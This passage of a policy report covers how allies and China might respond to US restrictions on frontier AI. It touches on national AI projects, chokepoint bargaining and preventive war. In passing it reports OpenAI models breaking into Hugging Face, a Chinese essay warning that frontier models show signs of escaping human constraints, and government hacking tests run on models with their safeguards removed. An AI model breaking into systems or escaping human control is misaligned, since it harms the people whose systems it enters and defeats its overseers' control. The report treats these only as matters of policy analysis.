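Governments sometimes pay to duplicate an ally's technology. The United States controls GPS, the satellite navigation system, and can deny the signal to others in a crisis. European governments built their own system, Galileo, although most of them were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a warning to Washington that friends may not believe its assurances. Duplication can also take a long time. Europe started developing Galileo in the early 2000s and did not offer a first public service until December 2016.

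AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) proposes the Eurofighter Typhoon as a model. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed the aircraft jointly and divided the work among their own companies. They founded the consortium in 1986, and the aircraft entered service 17 years later, in 2003. A data centre is much simpler to build than a fighter, but even if an AI project took only a third as long, newer systems would have replaced the leading ones several times before it finished.

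The main weakness of joint projects is slow decision-making, because each government wants jobs at home and a say in who uses the result. The EU's InvestAI fund aims to mobilise €200 billion and to support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but the EU has already scaled back its gigafactory plans, according to AI Frontiers. Companies may merge faster than governments can agree. Cohere is effectively acquiring Aleph Alpha, a leading German AI company, and one of its investors is the German retail group Schwarz.

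### Bargaining with a chokepoint

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for middle powers, including specialising in a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform. The best example is ASML, a Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's AI chips, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals.

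There is good evidence that a country can win concessions from the United States by restricting supplies it needs. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons, and the United States eased some of its own measures in the truce that followed. An ally would find it harder to make such a threat, because it usually wants American military protection as well as American AI.

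ASML's machines also contain American parts, including a light source made in California, so Washington could retaliate by stopping their production. A Dutch ban on new machines would affect American labs slowly, because TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it already has. The United States cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening, so a government that tried to bargain this way could lose access to models long before its own ban hurt anyone in America.

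Chokepoints take a long time to create. ASML spent more than €6 billion over about 17 years developing its most advanced type of machine. Japan is trying to gain a stronger position by putting more than ¥1.7 trillion (about $11 billion) of public money into Rapidus, a new company that plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. Rapidus may well succeed technically and still have no leverage, because buyers could buy from TSMC instead.

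Forethought suggests that governments could gain leverage without relying on chips by hosting secure data centres for American labs in return for guaranteed access, using so much AI that a cut-off would be expensive for the labs, or buying shares in them. The labs need compute badly. AI Frontiers points out that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity. European data centres could ease that shortage, though Europe would first have to deal with slow planning and expensive electricity.

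These arrangements give the labs a reason to lobby on behalf of foreign customers, but they do not bind the American government, so a company's guarantee is worth much less than one from Washington. In June, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners, although the company wanted to continue.

Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that ordinary trade may be enough to secure access if AI stays mostly civilian, because a country with a healthy AI-related industry gives American developers a reason to keep supplying it. If AI becomes central to military power, Leicht argues, middle powers will need strategic leverage as well as trade. The June order supports this, since officials justified it by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models.

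Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, objects to making access the goal. She leads EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure, and wants European governments and companies to buy from European suppliers so that those suppliers have the revenue to grow. On this view, a good bargain with Washington could do harm by removing the pressure to build an alternative.

Caffarra's case is strong for cloud services and data centres, where European companies already offer products. It is weaker for frontier models, because buying European on any scale would not give a European hospital a model as good as Mythos next year. Governments could combine the two approaches by buying European cloud services while bargaining for American models, and a decent fallback would strengthen their position in those negotiations.

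### Adopting open-weight models

The fastest response is to download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no foreign government can switch it off. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a state could run such models for government and essential services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting one to a national language costs less than $10 million. A government with suitable computers could do this within months.

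Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a model of South-East Asian languages. It had earlier used a model from the American company Meta. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap with the closed American models.

British and American government testers measured how large the gap still was in hacking:

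| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tester's own code through flaws in a browser engine | 0 of 41 tasks | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete break-ins on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10, for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did. Even so, a defender who wants to find flaws before an attacker does would be much worse off with Kimi K3 than with the closed models. The difference would matter much less for summarising documents or answering citizens' questions.

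A government also needs the hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which would cost $2–3 million at typical cluster prices. One such installation could serve only a limited number of people, so a national service would need many. Using a model through somebody else's website is no safer than relying on Claude was in June. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and regularly test switching over.

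The main weakness of relying on a stored Chinese model is that it will become outdated, and China could keep its future models closed. Washington might also press allies to avoid Chinese models. In July 2026, reports that it was considering restrictions led American start-ups and large technology companies to lobby against them. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and it is hard to prove that nobody has hidden unwanted behaviour in the weights. Running the model domestically does at least stop its developer from seeing the data.

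### Aligning with Washington

The United Arab Emirates has staked the most on its relationship with the United States. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has an agreement with the United States for a data-centre campus that could eventually use 5 gigawatts. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. Saudi Arabia is following a similar plan through HUMAIN, a state-backed company with more than $100 billion of planned investment. Governments can sign such agreements within months, but building the data centres takes years.

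The Gulf states get advanced chips much sooner than they could develop their own. They also develop models, including the Emirates' open-weight Falcon family. But the chips still come from America, and the Emirates had no exemption when the June order arrived.

Pax Silica is a broader, American-led version of alignment. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Members promise to cooperate on investment and to reduce risky dependencies, which mostly means those on China.

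The Pax Silica declaration is not a binding treaty and does not guarantee members access to American models. Four months after India joined, Indian users lost access to Fable 5, as did everyone else. Joining may weaken members' bargaining position, because it encourages countries that control useful chokepoints to coordinate with Washington before they have secured any commitments on models in return. Members do gain some influence over American plans, and for Japan and South Korea, good relations with their military protector matter a lot in themselves.

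Britain signed a technology partnership with the United States in September 2025, but the US government suspended talks on implementing it that December because of unrelated trade disputes. Disagreements over food standards or a tax can therefore set back AI cooperation even with a close ally.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate the same kind of terms for AI access that they expect for energy or defence supplies: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. An emergency might still override these terms, but they would make it harder to justify abruptly cutting off every ally.

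### A joint project with the United States, or without it

In the paper discussed earlier, Belfield proposes a more ambitious bargain, in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly fund the computers for frontier training runs. The proposal is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company builds the aircraft with money and parts from allied countries. Partners in higher tiers of that programme pay more and get more of the technology, a better chance at contracts and earlier deliveries.

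A joint project with allies would give Washington money and resources it lacks. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have most of the chip supply chain outside the United States, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. Belfield also thinks the project would have a clear enough lead to spend time on safety. Several governments would have to agree on how to use its AI, which would make secret misuse harder.

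Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements rather than measurements, and the low ranking on feasibility may matter more than all the others. The F-35, which several allies developed jointly, was late and well over budget.

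If the United States refused to include its allies, they could threaten to build their own project and withhold their resources from the American one. Belfield calls this a second-best option whose main flaw is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American forces to deter China. Britain and France could hardly replace that protection. The allies would also struggle to get chips, because American companies design nearly all of the best ones, although TSMC makes them.

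The threat could work even if it were not fully believable. A joint project that reached only 80% of American performance would give its members a much better fallback, and a dispute over chip supplies would slow the United States relative to China, so American officials might prefer to avoid one. But allies would also be hurting their own security, so they would probably have to show some real spending before anyone took the threat seriously.

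### Which response suits which future

Each of these strategies depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, defined by the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. For that scenario, the paper advises middle powers to hold a position in the supply chain that Washington would not want to lose.

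The table infers the other three pairings from the scenarios' names and matches each to the response that seems to suit it best.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Most suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Bargain with a chokepoint |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Align with Washington for a good place in the queue, and pool resources to catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt open-weight models and reorganise work around them quickly |
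| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt cheap models, and build national ones for local needs |

Building a national frontier model is a poor choice in most of these scenarios. One country probably can't close a large gap, and if the gap is small, it can download a free model that is nearly as good. Pooling resources is most likely to work when progress is slow, because the partners have time to finish a joint project.

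AI progress is currently fast, and the gap between open-weight models and the best American ones depends on the task. Kimi K3's results suggest that hacking and cyber defence are closer to Chokepoint World, while routine office work is closer to Transform or Die. A government could sensibly use open-weight models for most of its work and save its bargaining power for getting the best American models to the few agencies that need them.

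Carnegie finds that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where middle powers have the most to lose. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) has more practical advice for countries without one, which is to compete in adapting frontier AI to government and the economy, where a middle power can even lead. Wide adoption brings immediate benefits but makes a later cut-off more damaging, so a tested fallback matters more as adoption grows.

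### How Britain got back into American nuclear work

Britain faced a similar situation with the atomic bomb. In 1940 and 1941, scientists working in Britain showed that a bomb was practical, and their findings helped persuade the Americans to build one. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, including about two dozen at Los Alamos. In September 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

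The United States did not keep this promise after Roosevelt died in April 1945. American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which had been filed among naval papers, and most members of Congress had never heard of it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known in Britain as the McMahon Act, banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped start the project.

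In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Talks with the United States about renewing cooperation made some progress in 1949, but the arrest of Klaus Fuchs early the next year ruined them. Britain tested its first bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. It had now matched what the United States could do in 1945, but four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device hundreds of times as powerful.

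Britain continued its nuclear weapons programme and successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958, the US Congress let the government share weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" in building nuclear weapons, which at the time only Britain had. The United States and Britain signed an agreement the next day and have cooperated closely ever since.

Britain's exclusion lasted 12 years, and Britain ended it largely by showing that it could manage alone. This is the best historical argument for building a national model even if it is worse than the American one. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also helped, because the shock made Washington keener to combine its allies' scientific work with its own. France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no comparable agreement, partly because its relations with Washington were worse.

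Britain also gave up some independence to regain access to American nuclear technology. It came to rely on American weapon designs and, from the 1960s, on American missiles for its submarines. A government that used a national AI model to win access to American ones might well accept a similar dependence.

Catching up was much cheaper when Britain was developing atomic energy. When Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on it without telling Parliament clearly. That was about 0.16% of national income over five years, a share that would be around £5 billion a year today. Anthropic's compute alone costs about £30 billion a year, or 1% of Britain's national income, so matching it would take about six times the share spent on atomic energy, excluding researchers' pay. If Anthropic's compute spending quadruples again, matching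 it would take about 25 times that share by late 2027.

The comparison makes Britain's position today look slightly worse than it is, because Britain could buy last year's level of AI for far less. But a language model from 2026 may be nearly worthless by 2030, whereas a bomb from 1952 could still destroy a city in 1962. An AI programme would therefore have to catch up every year, while Britain had to do so twice in a decade to get its nuclear agreement with the United States.

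## How rival governments respond

Allies that lose access to American AI can bargain for it or use something else. The Chinese government can also take more control of its own labs and push them to work faster. It would not have to nationalise them, because it already has more power over private AI companies than the American government does. China's main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips. If the United States merged its labs, China could probably speed up enough to cancel much of the American gain, and if the merger went badly, China might finish ahead.

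### How China steers private labs

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, venture investors backed Moonshot AI, and Alibaba is a listed internet group. The Cairo Review argues that "state steering" describes the government's approach better than nationalisation, because officials shape what the labs build and sell without needing to own them.

Licensing gives officials control over products. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The company tests the model on banned topics, including political ones, and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which runs its own tests. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, so officials may know much less about a lab's research than about its products.

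The regulator can also investigate labs after their models launch. In September 2026 it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American news reports. If they had, two of China's best labs were using a model that Anthropic does not sell in China.

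The Chinese government also influences labs by buying from them, renting them computers and investing in them. The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity. The five-year plan for 2026–30 covers government purchases of compute, compute leasing, and a national system for monitoring and distributing compute. City funds have bought shares in some labs, including Zhipu AI. A lab that rents chips from a state company and sells to ministries has good reason to follow official priorities even without an order.

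The Chinese Communist Party's rules require a party branch in any company with three or more party members, though a branch in a private firm may have little influence over research. State bodies have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board, which gave the state a voice in the company for a small investment.

Since early 2026, China has required some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. In September, officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Huang (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many families the rule covers.

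A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September allows exit bans on people deemed to endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Huang adds that the regulation covers citizens who have broken technology export rules.

China also limits foreign ownership. Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The Chinese government banned the deal, and in August 2026 Manus cancelled the sale and returned to operating independently, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Stricter rules on Chinese investment abroad had taken effect on 1 July, according to Cheng's *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (2026).

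China still has no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the government's economic planning agency, said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for models from development to use. Developers are to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under supervision with lighter rules, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The American Super Intelligence Force had told its labs to report incidents a few weeks earlier, so the two governments now want much the same information.

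### Why seizing the labs could backfire

Chinese officials could take over DeepSeek far more easily than American officials could take over Anthropic. Keeping DeepSeek's researchers productive afterwards would be harder than the takeover itself. The Cairo Review points out that the best Chinese labs depend on elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. If a nationalised lab lost its best people or spent its time reporting to ministries, it could fall behind even with more chips.

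The Chinese government seems to understand this. In its planning documents, it promises to pay researchers better and make it easier for them to move between companies and institutes. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy.

Some evidence suggests that state pressure slows AI work, though none of it comes from an actual seizure. In 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one of the world's largest AI models, but private companies soon took the lead. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips. The training ran into repeated technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

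Investors can also lose confidence. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the $37 billion initial public offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was to start. A wider campaign against internet companies followed, and foreign investors became much more wary of Chinese technology. By February 2025 President Xi Jinping was meeting founders, including DeepSeek's, to encourage them.

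The travel limits may have a similar drawback. They keep established researchers in China, but an ambitious graduate might leave before becoming important enough to need permission. Chinese researchers in the United States would also have a reason not to return.

### What might prompt a takeover

The Cairo Review lists five developments that might lead the Chinese government to take harder measures:

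- An indispensable lab resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war, a crisis over Taiwan or crippling sanctions.
- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Labs escape official control by using foreign computers or foreign capital.

Parts of this list arguably came true in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos crossed a threshold in hacking ability, and Meta's purchase of Manus would have put a Chinese-founded company under foreign control. China's government blocked the sale and restricted travel, but it did not seize a lab. The Cairo Review expects the same order in future, with stricter licences, guaranteed state access, chip allocation and limits on offering models abroad before expropriation.

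Fear of losing control of AI could also push officials to intervene. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals people don't expect and even threaten human survival.

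*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay's remedies are laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, and do not include slowing down. Some readers may also take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had already reported in September that policymakers were preparing for some of these risks.

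Some Chinese labs are openly pursuing the kind of self-improvement that the *Qiushi* essay warns about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese officials who take the essay seriously would therefore have a safety reason to supervise labs more closely, whatever the United States did. American officials might well not believe that safety was the reason.

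### How supervision comes to look like mobilisation

A security dilemma arises when a state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their answers leave it no safer. With AI, it could develop as follows:

1. The American government asks an intelligence agency to test new models, because it wants to know what hackers could do with them.
2. Chinese officials know that the same agency spies on China, and conclude that it is getting new weapons early.
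3. They demand access to their own labs' models and reserve chips for the state.
4. American officials take this as proof that China's labs work for its military, so they restrict more models and move more researchers into secure buildings.
5. Chinese officials treat those restrictions as confirmation of what they feared at the start.

Governments have already taken several measures that could contribute to this process. For each, the last column below gives a hostile interpretation that an official could plausibly adopt, though nobody has documented it.

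| Measure | Reason given or likely at home | Hostile reading abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA may test models before release | Find cyber dangers early | Spies get first use of new weapons |
| The United States bars foreigners from Fable 5 | Keep the model from foreign military intelligence | America treats AI as an arsenal |
| China controls AI researchers' travel | Stop technology and staff leaking abroad | China is assembling a closed state workforce |
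| Chinese state companies build more compute | Support industry | China is stockpiling chips for a national project |

These readings are sometimes correct. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with help from Anthropic's engineers, so a Chinese official who saw a link between the lab and American espionage would have been right. It would still be a mistake to assume that every safety test serves espionage.

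American officials face similar uncertainty about China. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Yet in 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an arms company can use them without the lab's help. The vehicle is therefore weak evidence of what the lab intended.

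Private ownership gives a rival limited reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials already think this way, nationalising the labs would alarm them less than if they believed the labs were independent, but it would still remove any remaining doubt about the labs' ties to the state.

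American executives have strengthened this impression by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should use AI to keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese officials may take such remarks as signs of what the American government intends. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the nuclear comparison because his company's chips also run video games and medical scanners, though he has an interest in selling them to more countries.

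A promise not to misuse AI would help only if the rival believed it. Patell and Guest say the rival might doubt it because a government that keeps its word today might behave differently once AI had made it far more powerful, and because its leaders could change, or want more as domination became possible. Still, they think a rival unsure about American capabilities and aims would need less reassurance than one certain of the worst.

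*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes a similar loop in a diagram of how countries compete over AI. In this loop, an arms race may begin once governments base decisions on their strength relative to a rival's. The diagram is not yet quantified, so it shows how a race could start but not how likely one is.

### What Chinese writers made of American policy

According to an essay in the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts saw both the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the presence of the engineers working inside the NSA as proof that the American government would not let a private company's principles override national security. The essay does not name these analysts, so the claim is hard to check.

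Published Chinese commentary is more varied. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a September essay on AI and world order, describes a tightening of American state control. Its evidence includes the proposal for labs to transfer about 5% of their shares, and foreign reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. But Zhou thinks the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic exposed a deep contradiction inside the American government over who controls AI, so the essay does not portray a smoothly run military programme.

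A July article on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), makes almost the opposite complaint, that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. It cites the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face as an example of the result. The November essay in *Qiushi*, without naming the United States, accuses "certain countries" of stretching national security to cover AI and imposing repeated export controls. It blames this for declining trust between the major powers and for the difficulty of cooperating on military AI and joint risk assessment.

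A government that expects American carelessness would want prompt warning of accidents, while one that expects an American attack would want to catch up quickly. Three published articles are not enough to establish which fear is stronger among China's leaders, particularly since editors at party outlets choose what to print. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would see the June cut-off of Fable 5 mainly as a national-security move, but none of the three articles discussed the cut-off in detail.

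The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Phoenix reported that Xi and Trump agreed in September to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails", but China's published account of the meeting adds little detail. The *Qiushi* essay recommends building trust through less sensitive work first, such as disaster relief and public health. That is sensible, but it would leave officials uncertain about the most worrying models for some time.

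### How a response changes the lead

Suppose the leading country needs 24 months to build an AI system and its rival needs 30 to build the same system, so the leader is six months ahead. The leader merges its labs to go faster, and the rival may respond. Each country's finishing time is its original number of months divided by its speedup.

| Case | Leader's time | Rival's time | Leader's margin |
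|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months ahead |
| Leader works 1.25 times as fast | 19.2 | 30 | 10.8 ahead |
| Rival responds by working 1.5 times as fast | 19.2 | 20 | 0.8 ahead |
| Takeover slows leader to 0.9, rival reaches 1.2 | 26.7 | 25 | 1.7 behind |

A successful merger helps a great deal if the rival does nothing. But the rival needs to work only about 1.19 times as fast to bring the lead back to six months, and the merger would then give the leader no extra time for safety work. Both countries would also reach the dangerous stage sooner.

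A slow response weakens this effect without removing it. If the rival carried on as before for six months and then worked 1.5 times as fast, it would finish after 22 months, leaving the leader 2.8 months ahead. If it waited a full year, the lead would be 4.8 months, still shorter than before the merger.

Forethought thinks China might centralise its labs more quickly and efficiently than the United States. That is plausible, since Chinese officials could redirect chips while American officials were still negotiating with shareholders. The calculation also assumes that each country keeps a steady pace, but Patell and Guest point out that a small lead could grow if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. In that case, even a 0.8-month lead might be worth having.

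### Whether China has the chips to speed up

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese alternatives, but its manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's AI chip output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These forecasts could be too low if Chinese factories improve faster than expected.

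China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them. One Huawei system links 384 of the company's chips and outperforms a 72-chip Nvidia system from the same period, but it uses about four times as much power. Zhou writes that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI computing. That may be true in America, but it is much less convincing for China, which faces export controls on chips.

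Chinese labs have done well despite a shortage of chips. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in the independent tests that Zhou cites, though American companies have released several stronger models since. Good methods can therefore make up for some of the missing compute, so research does not slow in proportion to the shortage.

Pooling chips could speed up a Chinese project further. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times as many chips double the pace. This relationship is assumed for convenience and is not an established law. The project would then need 1.44 times as many chips to work 1.2 times as fast, and 2.25 times as many to work 1.5 times as fast. Combining the chips of two equal-sized labs would be enough for the smaller increase, and three would be enough for the larger. The government could do this by allocating chips,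 without taking ownership of any lab.

In practice, the gain would be smaller and would come only once, for the same reasons as in an American merger. A pace of 1.2 looks achievable, but holding 1.5 for 20 months would probably require more imported chips, more access to foreign data centres or a major improvement in methods.

The American government has some control over those imports. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. If the United States nationalised its labs to beat China, it would find such sales hard to justify. Ending them would slow China's response but also give Chinese officials a stronger reason to suspect American intentions.

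### The Soviet bomb before and after Hiroshima

Secrecy helped alert the Soviet Union to the American bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing nuclear fission research, and he wrote to Joseph Stalin that this was a sign of a secret weapons project. Soviet spies were already passing on British reports about a bomb, and later that year Stalin's government restarted work on uranium.

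The Soviet atomic bomb effort stayed small throughout the war with Germany. In spring 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had fewer than a hundred staff at his main laboratory, while the Manhattan Project was nearing its peak of about 130,000 workers. Stalin knew about the American project but did not try to match it. The war had left him few resources to spare, and he may have doubted that the weapon would work.

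The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet atomic bomb, led by Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. The committee could take workers and materials from the rest of the economy, and it also used prison labour. Igor Kurchatov's team started the programme's first reactor in December 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA later estimated that 330,000 to 460,000 people were working on the programme by 1950, most of them in mining.

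Espionage shortened the Soviet atomic bomb project, but Soviet scientists still had to check the stolen information because they feared it might be false. Klaus Fuchs and other spies supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The historian David Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the stolen information by 1951 or 1952, so the spies probably saved two or three years. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

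A shortage of uranium held back the Soviet bomb programme more than a lack of knowledge did. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945, and its first large supply included about 100 tonnes found in occupied Germany. Kurchatov said this find saved roughly a year. The programme then opened mines across the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Chips may limit China in a similar way, though a chip factory needs much more specialised equipment than a mine.

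American officials badly underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build its own atomic bomb. In mid-1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Anyone planning a national AI project around a fixed lead over China should allow for a similar error.

The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project is mixed evidence that nationalising AI would provoke a crash programme. Stalin knew about the state-run American project but responded on a large scale only after seeing the atomic bomb it had built. Chinese leaders can already see what private American labs produce, so an impressive new model might alarm them more than a change of ownership.

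Theft could also matter more than it did in the 1940s. Fuchs's documents explained how to build a bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to produce the plutonium. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished system, which China could run as soon as it had enough suitable chips. In the illustration above, a theft that saved the rival 12 months of work would let it finish in 18 months at its existing pace, slightly before a leader whose merger had gone well.

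## Whether a national programme makes conflict more likely

A rival that expected an American AI project to make the United States dominant might try to wreck it before it succeeded. Merging the labs under the state would probably strengthen that expectation, particularly if the government presented the project as a race. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage are the more realistic danger, and they could escalate. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres is still unlikely. State ownership might also make an agreement easier to reach, though the nuclear record suggests that this benefit is limited.

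### Why a rival might attack early

In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and sounded out Moscow, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against it. Soviet officials considered a strike in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but also held back. So governments have been much less willing to attack the programmes of large countries that could hit back.

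*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to expect similar caution over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a programme, and a missile strike would risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and his colleagues think leaders might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. President John F. Kennedy took a comparable risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

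War could also start because both sides misjudge their strength. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of models are often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

Taiwan adds to the danger because AI labs depend on its chips and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Conversely, Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish.

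Researchers disagree about how likely preventive war is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would push governments towards it. Patell and Guest place Burdette among those who think it least likely and Dan Hendrycks at the other extreme. Hendrycks wants to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

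### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to try to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. Each power would therefore threaten to disable the other's project. If both threats were believable, neither side would gain by trying to dominate. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

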